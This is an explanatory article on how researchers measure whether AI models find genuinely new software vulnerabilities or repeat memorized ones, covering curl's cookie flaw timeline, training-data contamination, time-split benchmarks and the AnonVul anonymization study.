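# Measuring whether AI models find new software vulnerabilities or repeat known ones

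## What a vulnerability report is and what makes one new

A vulnerability is a software defect that lets someone cross a security boundary the software should enforce, for example by reading another user's data. People have looked for vulnerabilities for decades by reading code and running automatic tools on it, and large language models now do this too. Anthropic (2026), for example, publishes a dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in widely used open-source software, whose source code anyone may read. When a model reports a flaw, maintainers have to ask whether it is real, as they always have with reports from scanners and human researchers. A second question, specific to language models, is whether the model worked out the flaw from the code or repeated something from its training data, which includes enormous amounts of public text and code, including old security advisories.

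Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main international catalogue of vulnerabilities, a defect with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Individual projects make finer distinctions. The maintainers of curl, a free program and code library that many applications use to transfer data over networks, keep a list of problems they do not accept as vulnerabilities. It includes small memory leaks and most crashes that a malicious server can cause, because, they reason, such a server can already do comparable harm by stalling. The maintainers will probably still fix these defects, but as ordinary bugs.

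Finding a flaw also differs from developing an exploit, which means working out how to use the flaw to make software do something unauthorized. The research group Epoch AI distinguished the two abilities in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development, but that its practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

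### One flaw, from commit to catalogue

Version 8.13.0 of curl, released in April 2025, contained a mistake in the code that handles cookies, the small pieces of data that a website stores on a visitor's machine. Under certain conditions, the program read past the end of a memory buffer when it compared two cookie paths. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, found the mistake, and curl received the report on August 11, according to curl's advisory *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025).

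A vulnerability report is usually a short document. The default form on GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code, has fields for a summary, details, impact and a proof of concept, which is an input or script that demonstrates the flaw. The report then goes through triage, in which reviewers decide whether it is valid, new and serious. curl's founder and lead maintainer, Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described a team of seven who did this in private with the reporter. They dismissed most reports quickly. Some turned out to concern plain bugs, which the team moved to the public bug tracker, and a small fraction were confirmed as vulnerabilities. The team confirmed the cookie flaw and gave it the lowest of curl's four severity grades. The US cybersecurity agency CISA disagreed and scored it 7.5 out of 10, or "high". CISA's score is now in the official catalogue entry,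 the CVE Program's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025).

Stenberg wrote the fix the same evening. His patch, which the Linux distribution openSUSE stores as *File curl-CVE-2025-9086.patch of Package curl.43132* (2025), has the heading "cookie: don't treat the leading slash as trailing". It credits Google Big Sleep, which might have alerted a careful reader, but it doesn't mention security. For flaws of low or medium severity, the curl team normally proposed the fix in the public code repository and didn't mention security until the next release, at most eight weeks away. It held back fixes for more severe flaws until about 48 hours before the release. Only two of the roughly eighty vulnerabilities confirmed in the preceding five years or so were more severe, so under this practice nearly every fix was public before anyone explained its purpose.

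| Date | Event | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | curl 8.13.0 ships with the mistake | The faulty code, with nothing to mark it as faulty |
| August 11 | curl receives the report; Stenberg writes the fix | The corrected code, once it reached the repository, as an ordinary change |
| August 16 | curl reserves a CVE number | Nothing further |
| September 5 | curl alerts Linux distributions privately | Nothing further |
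| September 10 | curl 8.16.0 ships with the advisory | A full explanation and the affected versions |
| September 12 | The CVE record appears | A catalogue entry, which other databases copy |

The April date corrects curl's original advisory, in which the mistake was traced to version 7.31.0, from 2013. In January 2026 Samuel Henrique, investigating the flaw for the Linux distribution Debian, tested one version after another and traced it to a much later commit (one recorded change to the code). In *CVE-2025-9086 introduced later than originally assessed?*, Stenberg (2026) agreed and attributed the error to his own sloppy reading of the file's history. The correction cut the flaw's bug age, the time from its entry into the code to its discovery, from twelve years to a few months.

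CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The CVE Program authorizes organizations to assign CVE numbers, and curl is one of them, so it numbers its own flaws. GitHub Security Advisories supply a second identifier, the GHSA. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* explains that maintainers can draft an advisory and prepare the fix privately, and that a reserved CVE number discloses nothing until they publish the advisory. The cookie flaw has both identifiers, CVE-2025-9086 and GHSA-v676-f8gm-92r9. JuliaLang, the project behind the Julia programming language, links to the GHSA in its own records.

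The flaw was a zero-day (unknown to those who could fix it) until August 11 and an n-day (already disclosed) from September 10. Neither term quite fits the thirty days in between, which makes that period hard to handle when testing a model.

### When a flaw can enter training data

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Contamination is the presence of test cases, or their answers, in that data. The cookie flaw has at least two dates to compare with the cutoff, those of its fix and its advisory. A model with a cutoff in July 2025 could have learned only the faulty code. If the fix had reached the public repository by the end of August, a model with a cutoff then could have trained on both the faulty and the corrected version of the same function. The difference between them is most of the answer, even though no public text yet called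 it a vulnerability. Only a model with a cutoff after September 10 could have trained on the advisory itself.

This order of events is the usual one. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, followed 832 CVEs in Maven, a large ecosystem of Java packages, and found that maintainers had fixed 43% of them silently, with no link to any public account of a vulnerability. They could date every step for 593 of the CVEs, and in 553 of these (93%) the fix preceded the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). When the fix was not silent, a public report of the problem nearly always preceded the NVD entry too, in 248 of 261 cases. The NVD date may slightly overstate the wait after a fix. The NVD typically lists a CVE within an hour of its publication, but a project's own advisory can come earlier, as curl's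 did by two days.

Some waits are far longer. In one group of CVEs that *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) selected for their delays, the median time from patch to disclosure was 599 days. These cases are not typical, but they show how long an unlabeled fix can sit in a public repository. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* advises maintainers to announce security fixes as such and says that unlabeled ones are not uncommon.

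Researchers who build datasets therefore have to choose which date to assign each flaw. Dou, Bahsi and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *Enhancing Continual Learning for Software Vulnerability Prediction*, used the disclosure date, because fix commits often come weeks or months earlier and they wanted to train only on what practitioners knew at the time. That suits their purpose, but the fix date is safer for checking whether a finished model's training data could have included the flaw. Sometimes even the fix date is too late. curl, for example, now asks people to file reports of low and medium severity directly in its public tracker, so a report can enter training data before a fix exists.

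### What a model may bring to a known flaw

Suppose a tester gives a model the source code of curl 8.15.0 and the model points to the cookie mistake. The model may have seen the advisory in training, matched it to the file, and repeated it. It may not remember the advisory but know curl, for example how the project arranges its cookie code and how other functions depend on it. Or it may know only the general type of error. Reading beyond a buffer is common enough to have its own number, CWE-125, in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of types of mistake.

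A model that recalls the advisory is repeating a memorized answer, so its result doesn't show how well it would do on a flaw that nobody has described. Using general knowledge of error types is legitimate, since textbooks teach it and clients pay security auditors for it.

Familiarity with the codebase is the disputed case. A maintainer who has read curl's source for twenty years finds flaws faster because of it, and this isn't considered cheating. A model that searches popular open-source software will have the same advantage in actual use, so a test that removes it will understate what the model can do there. But the advantage disappears on a company's private code, where a score from famous programs will overstate the model's ability. Whether a test should remove the advantage therefore depends on where the model will be used. The harder problem is that familiarity can include the answer.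 If the training data held curl's repository from before and after a fix, a model that says a length check in the older version looks wrong may be reasoning about the code or recalling the newer version, and its report would read the same either way.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, tried to separate these. Their benchmark, AnonVul, consists of flaws in an application's own rules about who may see or do what. In one experiment they left the software's name visible and sorted the prior knowledge that the AI agents mentioned into application-specific knowledge, such as remembered interfaces, and vulnerability-specific knowledge, such as past advisories. Agents mentioned some prior knowledge in 31.3% of the runs, and vulnerability-specific knowledge in 24.2%. These shares are only rough measures of memory. They could be too low, because an agent can use what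 its model retains without writing it down. They could also be too high, because an agent can mention a vulnerability without remembering a relevant one. An agent working on Graylog, a program for managing logs, referred to "CVE-2024-XXXX", a placeholder that identifies no vulnerability, and another pursued old vulnerabilities in the code-hosting application Gitea that were unrelated to the target. The vulnerability-specific category also includes hunches about where a given product tends to be weak, so it is much broader than recall of the right advisory.

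### Valid or invalid, new or known

A vulnerability report is valid if the flaw it describes is a real vulnerability, and new if nobody had reported or fixed that flaw before. Neither depends on the model that wrote the report. The examples below use an imaginary library that resizes images.

| | New | Known |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | A malformed image makes the library read past a buffer. The maintainers reproduce the problem and find no earlier trace of it. | A malformed image makes the library read past a buffer. The maintainers fixed this in the spring and published an advisory. |
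| **Invalid** | A function fails to check an image's width, according to the report. In fact every caller checks the width first. Nobody has made this claim before. | An administrator can crash the library by editing its settings file, according to the report. The maintainers rejected the same claim last year. |

The invalid row includes both plain errors and real defects that are bugs but not vulnerabilities. Invalid reports can also be memorized, because curl publishes every report it receives once the team has dealt with it, including the rejected ones. A model can therefore pick up a refuted claim from its training data as easily as a sound one.

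A model that reports a known flaw has not necessarily recalled it. It may have worked the flaw out afresh, and must have done so if neither its training data nor the material it could consult during the test held any trace of the answer. If a flaw is new, the model can't have recalled an advisory for it, because none existed. But a silently fixed flaw has no advisory either, so the lack of one doesn't show that a flaw is new. For example, a model given last year's version of the image library may report a flaw that appears in no catalogue, but the report is a duplicate if the maintainers repaired that flaw months ago.

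### Precision, recall and the "false-positive rate"

Evaluators summarize reports with a few ratios, whose names are often confusing. Suppose an invented program has 1,000 functions. Evaluators have planted one flaw in each of 20 functions, and the other 980 are clean. A model flags 25 functions, 15 of which contain a planted flaw.

Precision is the number of valid reports divided by the number of reports reviewed, here 15/25, or 60%. Recall, which here does not refer to memory, is the number of flaws found divided by the total number of flaws, 15/20, or 75%. The false-positive rate, strictly defined, is the number of clean functions wrongly flagged divided by the total number of clean functions, 10/980, or about 1%. Many people would instead say this model has a false-positive rate of 40%, because 10 of its 25 reports were wrong, but that figure is one minus precision.

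Calculating the strict false-positive rate requires a count of the clean code that the model correctly left alone. Some tests provide that count, such as the one by Dou and colleagues, in which a classifier had to give a verdict on both functions in each pair, one from before a fix and one from after. A model searching through curl gives no verdict on the functions it passes over. It is also unclear whether to count functions, lines or paths through the program, and nobody can certify that the unflagged code is clean. Published "false-positive rates" for open-ended searches are therefore usually one minus precision. The figure of more than 80% that Dou and colleagues cite for conventional code scanners in industry is presumably also one minus precision. As a strict rate, it would mean that the scanners flagged more than four out of every five clean pieces of code.

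Precision, the share of reports that describe real vulnerabilities, can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. Epoch AI said Mythos Preview had a lower false-positive rate than earlier models, but also that on curl the model reported one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives, a precision of 20% on a sample of five. Yet according to Epoch AI, curl's maintainers remarked on how few false positives there were, and four bad reports are not many to read even if they are most of the total.

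Anthropic's dashboard has a "true positive rate", which its glossary defines as the share of findings reviewed by outside security firms that those firms confirmed as real. In statistics, this share is called precision, and "true positive rate" is another name for recall. The dashboard's rate includes duplicates and findings that maintainers decline to fix. A high rate is evidence that the flaws exist, but it does not show how many were new or how many the maintainers would accept as vulnerabilities.

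A worse problem with recall is that nobody can know it for real software, because the calculation needs the total number of flaws in the program, including undiscovered ones. Any total for curl made before August 2025 would have left out the cookie mistake. Evaluators can use a list of known flaws instead, but then they are measuring recall only against that list. AnonVul works this way, with one target flaw per test and an automatic check, or oracle, that responds only to that flaw. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects in Gitea but not the target, Yang and colleagues scored the attempt as a failure.

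## Testing on flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends

A model can't have memorized an advisory published after its training data ended. Evaluators therefore use a time split, comparing a model's results on flaws disclosed before its training cutoff with its results on flaws disclosed afterwards. A model that does much better on the older flaws may have memorized some of the answers. The check needs only a disclosure date for each flaw and a cutoff date for the model, but both are harder to establish than one might expect.

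### How a time split works

Evaluators sort known flaws into an older group, disclosed before the model's training cutoff, and a newer group, disclosed after it. They give the model the same task on both groups, with the same tools and budget, and compare the success rates. If the model solves 60% of the older flaws and 40% of the newer ones, and the groups are equally hard, the 20-point gap is what the model gained from having seen the older flaws, or related material, in training. A gap can also arise by chance, so evaluators usually report a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the cutoff made no difference. By convention, a gap with a p-value under 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

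Evaluators have sorted flaws by the date an organization reserved the CVE number, the date of the commit that fixed the flaw, and the date the CVE record appeared. These dates can fall on different sides of a model's training cutoff. curl reserved the number for its cookie flaw on August 16, 2025, and the record appeared on September 12. For a model whose training data ended on August 31, the flaw counts as older by its reservation date but newer by its record date. It would also count as older by its fix date if the fix had reached the public repository by August 31.

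The best date to use is the date the answer became public, which depends on the task. For finding or repairing a flaw, that is usually the date of the fix, because "the patch itself provides a roadmap to the bug" (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). The reservation date is the least informative of the three, because reserving a number discloses nothing.

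Wrong dates tend to hide memorization. In the example above, suppose the training data already contained the fixes for a quarter of the newer flaws. The model would solve those at the older group's rate of 60%, so its score on the newer group would rise from 40% to 45%, and the gap would shrink to 15 points. The gap also shrinks when flaws the model hasn't seen are placed in the older group. If evaluators find no gap, they may have sorted the flaws incorrectly.

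### Two comparisons that found no clear gap

SEC-bench is a benchmark of 200 known flaws in C and C++ programs. An AI agent receives a description of a flaw and has to write either a proof of concept or a patch. To check for contamination, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *SEC-bench*) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on 15 flaws drawn at random from before the training cutoff and 15 from after it. They dated each flaw by when its CVE number was reserved.

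Lee and colleagues found no significant difference overall between the older and newer flaws (p = 0.27). No success rate differed by more than 6.7 percentage points, or one flaw in a group of 15. GPT-4o wrote one working proof of concept for the older flaws and none for the newer ones, but it patched five older flaws and six newer ones. Claude 3 Haiku patched three older flaws and two newer ones. It wrote no working proof of concept for either group, so that comparison was uninformative.

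Groups this small could hardly have produced a statistically significant difference. GPT-4o patched six of the 15 newer flaws. It would have had to patch 13 of the 15 older ones for the difference to be significant by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions in small samples. Chance variation between runs is also at least as large as the gaps between the two groups. When Lee and colleagues ran another model, o3-mini, five times, its success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9%.

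The check is also limited because it covered only two models, which Lee and colleagues chose for their early training cutoffs so that enough flaws would have been disclosed afterward. It left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the benchmark's best results, 18% for proofs of concept and 34% for patches.

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more cases. They took 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from Google's KernelCTF program, which pays researchers to demonstrate exploits. Their agent received the patch for each flaw and had to produce a proof of concept that crashes the unpatched kernel. Of the 100 flaws, 58 were patched before the models' training cutoff of September 30, 2024, and 42 were patched after it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 34 of the older flaws (58.6%) and 22 of the newer ones (52.4%). GPT-5.1 Codex, at a lower reasoning setting,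 reproduced 28 (48.3%) and 19 (45.2%). Neither difference is close to statistically significant (p = 0.55 and p = 0.84).

The study checks more carefully than most whether the groups are comparable. Race conditions, which depend on the timing of events, were much harder for the agent and made up 24% of each group. The mix of memory errors was also similar.

Pu and colleagues conclude that success is not sensitive to the cutoff, which is a little stronger than their data support. The 95% confidence interval for the Codex Max gap, calculated from those counts, runs from about 14 percentage points in favor of the newer flaws to about 26 in favor of the older ones. That rules out heavy reliance on memory, but not a moderate benefit from it. In a second run on all 100 flaws, Codex Max succeeded on 52 instead of 56, and the outcome changed for 18 flaws.

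The agent already has the patch, so it only has to work out or recall how to trigger the flaw. KernelCTF publishes write-ups and exploit code for many cases, but only after a grace period. Some flaws in the older group may therefore have been patched before the cutoff but written up after it, so the model had no write-up to memorize. The patch date is probably too early a dividing line for this task, and using it would shrink any gap between the older and newer groups.

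### Kernel repairs and Java methods

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports a more consistent gap on Live-kBench, a benchmark built from 534 Linux kernel bugs. The bugs come from Syzbot, an automated system that feeds the kernel generated inputs and reports the crashes. Not all of the bugs are vulnerabilities. Developers fixed 218 of them by the end of January 2025, the paper's cutoff, and the other 316 afterwards.

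An agent has to repair each bug, and Huang and colleagues score its patch in two ways. They test whether the patch stops the crash, and they have another model judge whether it is equivalent to the developers' own, meaning that it has the same structure and logic apart from variable names. Equivalence is the better indicator of memory because there are many ways to stop a crash, and a model that has seen the developers' fix is more likely to produce that one.

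| Model and measure | Fixed before the cutoff | Fixed after | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, crash stopped at first attempt | 78.4% | 72.2% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, crash stopped within ten attempts | 92.2% | 88.9% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, equivalent patch at first attempt | 15.6% | 13.0% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, equivalent patch within ten attempts | 33.0% | 26.3% | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, crash stopped, average of three attempts | 67.9% | 61.8% | 6.0 |
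| Claude Sonnet 4.5, equivalent patch, average of three attempts | 13.3% | 11.3% | 2.0 |

Huang and colleagues report that agents do "up to 25%" better on older bugs. That figure is relative. The success rates were 33.0% on older bugs (72 of 218) and 26.3% on newer ones (83 of 316), a difference of 6.8 percentage points. They call the gap significant, but a simple comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is borderline by the usual statistical standard.

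Still, every row of the table shows a difference in the same direction. As Gemini 3 Pro gets more attempts, its advantage on older bugs shrinks for stopping the crash and grows for matching the developers' patch. One would expect this pattern if the model had partly memorized the real fix and reproduced it in only some attempts, but also if it had learned the older code better and wrote more like that code's developers.

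The two groups look fairly similar otherwise. The older group covers 46 parts of the kernel, 38 of which also occur in the newer group. Fixes are at most five lines long for 42% of the older bugs and 47% of the newer ones, so by that measure the newer bugs are, if anything, slightly easier.

In all of these tests, the agent starts from a flaw that somebody else has found. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) is closer to discovery, because the model labels single methods (functions) from Java programs as vulnerable or not. For each model, the paper divides the test set into a "risky" subset, with CVEs published up to the model's cutoff, and a "clean" subset, with CVEs published later. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, calculated on a sample of 200 methods to save money.

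| Model | Cutoff used | Risky share of the full test set | F1, whole sample | F1, clean part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

Szolnoki and Antal's figures show three of these four models scoring higher on the clean subset and DeepSeek-v3 scoring lower, although their text says all four score higher. Memorization would produce the opposite of the pattern in those three. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the risky subset happens to contain harder flaws, which may be right. The share of vulnerable methods may also differ between the subsets, and F1 tends to rise with that share. If the sample mirrors the full test set, Claude Sonnet 4's clean subset has only about 80 methods, too few for a difference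 of 0.04 to mean much.

The clean subset is probably still partly contaminated. Szolnoki and Antal sorted the flaws by publication date, so some in that subset presumably had public fixes before the training cutoff.

### Remembered fixes or familiar code

If a model does clearly worse on flaws disclosed after the cutoff, it may have memorized the fixes for earlier flaws, or it may know the older code better. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came to favor the second explanation in *CVE-Factory*.

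CVE-Factory is a system of AI agents that turns CVE entries into repair tasks, each with a running copy of the vulnerable software. Luo and colleagues used it to build LiveCVEBench, which has 190 tasks from 153 repositories, drawn from CVEs published between May and December 2025. The model under test gets a complaint written in the style of an ordinary user and has to repair the software. The repair must pass one set of tests for whether the vulnerability is gone and another for whether everything still works. Luo and colleagues tried ten models in four agent frameworks and compared each model's results on CVEs from before and after its release date. All did worse on the later ones, except Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of the frameworks.

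Luo and colleagues first say that this drop may reflect contamination and a change in the kinds of flaws reported. After examining logs of the agents' work, they attribute it mainly to the models' familiarity with the repositories. They argue that the models find faulty code sooner in projects they know, even if they don't remember exact patches. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit at step 6.4 for CVEs from before its release and at step 10.3 for later ones. GPT-5.1-Codex began editing by step 6 on one earlier flaw, but on a later one it explored for 34 steps and ran out of time while struggling to set up tools for checking its work.

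This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A model that remembered where the developers had patched a file would also start editing early, so the delay before editing doesn't show whether a model was familiar with the code or recalled the patch. In the case where GPT-5.1-Codex ran out of time, part of the trouble was with the tools rather than the code.

Splitting at the release date, as Luo and colleagues do, raises a further problem because training data usually ends well before release. Pu and colleagues give September 30, 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-5.1-Codex, and every CVE in LiveCVEBench dates from May 2025 or later. By that cutoff, both of the GPT-5.1-Codex examples came out long after the model's training data ended. The model could hardly have memorized either advisory, which fits the view that recall isn't the cause. But its release date, which falls between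 the two examples, shouldn't have affected its knowledge of the two projects either. One project may be better known than the other, or one flaw easier to fix.

Even so, the possibility that Luo and colleagues raise affects every time split. Recall of a fix depends on when the fix became public, but familiarity depends on the code around the flaw, which may be much older. If a flaw disclosed yesterday is in a function that has been public for ten years, a model will be very familiar with the function even though its training data never described the flaw. A time split puts that flaw in the same group as a new flaw in a project that started last month.

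A model may score higher on flaws disclosed before its training data ends because it memorized the fixes or because it is familiar with the code. Memorized fixes are no evidence of skill, but familiarity with the code is a real advantage if the model will search the same programs. Splitting the flaws by disclosure date can't distinguish these explanations, but hiding the program's identity is one way to try to separate them.

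### Uncertain cutoffs, leaked answers and changing flaws

Researchers don't always agree on a model's cutoff. Lee and colleagues give September 2023 for GPT-4o, while Szolnoki and Antal give October. Szolnoki and Antal use March 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, but Huang and colleagues use January 2025 for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two Claude dates probably refer to different things, since it would be odd for the newer model to have older data. A developer may state the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable or the later date of its newest training data. If January 2025 is only the date up to which Claude Sonnet 4.5's knowledge is reliable, the model may have seen some of the fixes that Live-kBench counts as new to it.

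Luo and colleagues avoided part of this problem by splitting the flaws at the model's release date. The newer group then contains only flaws disclosed too late for the model to have trained on them, but the older group mixes flaws it could have seen with flaws it couldn't.

Testing on flaws disclosed after the training data ends doesn't help if the model can look up the answer during the test. All the flaws in these benchmarks are public by the time anyone runs them, so an agent with web access could search for the advisories. Pu and colleagues blocked internet access and also told the agent not to search for existing proofs of concept.

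Answers can also leak into the test materials. Lee and colleagues found that some bug reports included the developers' patch, which an agent could have copied, and they removed these passages by hand. Luo and colleagues checked their automatically built tasks and rejected 145 for faults in construction, including 24 in which the environment already contained the fix. Such leaks can raise scores on both old and new flaws, so a small gap between the two scores does not rule them out.

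Newer flaws may also be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to training. AI-related software accounts for a tenth of the tasks in LiveCVEBench, and Luo and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks had no flaws in such tools. A more extreme example is VentiVul, a set of 200 CVEs in Linux and in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) collected only CVEs disclosed from May 1, 2025 onward. They tested language models released before then and conventional detectors that they had trained on older datasets. Performance dropped sharply, and most models could not reliably tell a vulnerable function from its patched version.

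That drop reflects the rarity of vulnerable functions in VentiVul as well as dates. Only 263 of its 13,326 functions are vulnerable, about 2%, compared with 6% to 46% in the four older datasets. When real flaws are that rare, even a detector that seldom flags clean code will raise mostly false alarms.

A model may even change its behavior at the cutoff when it has no answers to recall. In academic citation checking, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found in *HALLMARK* that most language models were too quick to flag papers published after the models' training data ended.

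### Test sets that keep moving

A fixed test set goes out of date as newer models appear. In JavaVulBench's test set, 12% of the data is at risk of having appeared in GPT-4o's training data, compared with 59% for Claude Sonnet 4, whose cutoff is 17 months later. Eventually, the set will contain no flaws disclosed after the newest models' cutoffs.

A rolling test set adds new flaws on a schedule so that it can still test models with more recent training data. Live-kBench's crawler collects bugs from Syzbot every week, and anyone can filter them by fix date to make a separate split for each new model. The benchmark can also include bugs that nobody has fixed yet. These have no developers' patch to leak, but also none to compare the model's patch with, so the evaluation can only check whether the crash stops.

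*N-Day-Bench* (2026), by a developer who posts as mufeedvh, applies the idea to finding flaws. Each month, mufeedvh explains, the system takes new cases from GitHub's security advisories and restores each repository to the last commit before the patch. One model reads the advisory and writes an answer key. The model under test, which never sees the patch, gets 24 commands to explore the code and then writes a report. A third model grades the report without being told which model wrote it. The system uses only repositories with at least 10,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and drops advisories that are too ambiguous. Restricting the test to popular projects probably means the models are already familiar with the code, even when the flaws are new.

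In April 2026 the system scanned 1,000 advisories and accepted 47, according to AI Beat (2026), a site that covers AI news. Each case is therefore worth about two percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 15 points below the other models that month, a gap of about seven cases. AI Beat cautions that scores from a single run on such a small set can vary a lot, and expects monthly repetition to smooth out the variation. It may, but the flaws also change each month, so a model may score higher in May than in April only because the flaws were easier.

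A monthly refresh doesn't guarantee that the answers are new, because N-Day-Bench selects cases by the date of the advisory, not the date of the fix. For most flaws, the delay between the two is probably shorter than the time between a model's cutoff and its release, but some fixes will predate the cutoff. mufeedvh makes the modest claim that the refresh stays ahead of contamination "or at least makes the contamination window honest".

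A test set made up only of new flaws can give a score less affected by memorization, but to measure how much a model has memorized, evaluators also need older flaws of similar difficulty for comparison. When all the flaws are new, the quality of the grading matters more than the dates. A reader of mufeedvh's launch announcement described a case in which neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 found the file named in the instructions, yet the grading model marked GPT-5.4's attempt as a miss and Claude's as "excellent".

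The first version also had no cases without a flaw, so a model that reported something every time would not be penalized. mufeedvh agreed this was a gap and planned to add false-positive rates from the next run. The cases and logs of the models' actions are on a public website, so each month's set remains unseen only until a new model trains on it.

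## Hiding which program the model is looking at

Evaluators anonymize a program by removing names, versions and other clues to its identity while keeping its behavior. A model should then do worse if it relies on what it remembers about the product, and about as well as before if it works only from the program it is given. Yang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University built AnonVul, a benchmark that applies this idea to vulnerabilities.

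### How AnonVul disguises a program

AnonVul contains 132 flaws that became public between January 1, 2025 and March 1, 2026, in software from nine programming-language ecosystems. All are business-logic flaws, meaning breaches of an application's own rules. For example, in the log-management program Graylog, a user with few privileges could obtain an access token with administrator privileges. Such a flaw causes no crash and matches no generic pattern, so an agent has to understand the application to find it. Yang and colleagues started with 154 candidates and dropped 22, mostly because the public evidence was too thin to rebuild the flaw faithfully.

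The anonymization rules keep everything that describes how the application works, including its roles, permissions and workflows. They remove or replace whatever identifies the product, such as its name, a version or an advisory number. This includes details that identify it only in combination, since a particular set of web routes, headers and port numbers can identify a program even if each is common. Graylog became "operations-console", the address for creating tokens got a new name, and 13 other identifying details changed.

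Yang and colleagues then search the source files and names that the agent will see for remaining clues to the program's identity. They also run ordinary tasks with made-up users and inspect the pages, headers and logs that the application produces. They repair whatever they find and repeat both checks until no known clue remains. To confirm that the flaw survived, they replay a proof of concept that human reviewers validated earlier. It must still work on the disguised vulnerable version and fail on the disguised patched version. This test shows that the flaw is still there, but not that it is as easy to find as before.

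### What the name was worth

Six AI systems each tried to trigger every flaw twice, once with only the running application and once with a read-only copy of its source code as well. Each attempt had a limit of 20 minutes and $5, and a hidden oracle checked whether the agent had triggered the target flaw. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, succeeded in 61 of its 264 attempts (23.11%). MiniMax M2.5 came last with 12 successes (4.55%). Sixty-nine of the 132 flaws were not found by any system.

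For the identity experiment, Yang and colleagues restored the product, package and version names for 20 of the flaws, but gave no hint of the advisory or the exploit. Six systems tried each flaw in two settings, making 240 attempts with the names and 240 without. The systems succeeded in 51 attempts on the anonymized software (21.25%) and 98 on the named software (40.83%).

Each attempt on the named software is paired with an attempt on the anonymized software, with the same flaw, system and setting. The 240 pairs divide as follows.

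| | Found with the name | Missed with the name |
|---|---|---|
| **Found without the name** | 34 | 17 |
| **Missed without the name** | 64 | 125 |

The name therefore coincided with 64 new successes and 17 new failures, a net gain of 47. For comparison, access to the source code raised the success rate on the full benchmark from 11.11% to 18.06%. The two figures come from different sets of flaws, but the name seems to have helped at least as much as the source code.

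Each system tried each version only once, so some of these changes are due to chance. Yang and colleagues reran ten successful and ten failed attempts from the study under identical conditions. Five of the successes became failures, and all ten failures remained failures. They chose the sample to include those five reversals, so half is not the normal rate, but the reruns show that a system can lose a success without any change to the software. Chance probably explains some of the 17 new failures, but it is a less likely explanation for the 64 new successes.

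The choice of flaws is another reason for caution. Yang and colleagues picked the 20 for a balanced mix of successes and failures in the main evaluation, and used those same runs as the anonymized half of the comparison. Choosing cases by their results can produce a change by itself, because unusually good or bad results tend to move back toward the average on a second try. Here that would probably have worked against the finding, because the 20 flaws had a higher success rate than the whole benchmark (21% against 15%). Repeating the anonymized runs should have given slightly worse results, if anything.

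The 20-point gain applies to these 20 flaws and may not hold for all 132. It also depends heavily on one of them. The systems found the flaw in Copyparty, a file-sharing program, in 2 of 12 attempts without the program's name and in all 12 with it. GPT-5.4 made both of the finds without the name, so the other five systems went from 0 of 10 to 10 of 10. Without Copyparty, the overall rate would have risen from 21.5% to 37.7%, a gain of 16 points instead of 20.

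### Product knowledge or remembered flaws

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on identity clues. The results support that, but they don't show that the models recalled the flaws, because a name can help a model recall either an advisory or how the product works.

In the Copyparty case, the most dramatic one, the model seems to have relied more on ordinary product knowledge than on memory of the advisory. In the one run that Yang and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no source code and mentioned Copyparty's search interface before it first triggered the flaw. A human tester could have learned about that interface from a manual. The model may also have remembered the advisory, but the run as described can be explained without it.

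On Graylog, the discovery rate was 40% lower without the program's name, across all systems and settings. The difference is small in absolute terms, because with 12 attempts per version, a 40% drop could mean five successes falling to three. Trying to recall known vulnerabilities didn't reliably help either. Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM 5.2 all tried to recall past Graylog vulnerabilities and still didn't find the flaw.

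On Gitea, the name misled Kimi K2.6. The target was a flaw that let a user with read-only access see an unpublished release, but the model spent its run on old, unrelated problems, such as a weakness in how the program handles attachments. Yang and colleagues fairly use this case to show that recall is not the same as skill at discovery. But Kimi K2.6 had also missed the flaw in both of its attempts on the anonymized version, so the name didn't turn a success into a failure.

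In the 240 attempts on named software, agents mentioned prior knowledge in 75 and knowledge of vulnerabilities in 58. They mentioned vulnerabilities more often than in attempts on anonymized software. These counts don't show whether the attempts that mentioned old vulnerabilities were the ones that succeeded. In the Graylog and Gitea runs, for example, agents mentioned old vulnerabilities and failed.

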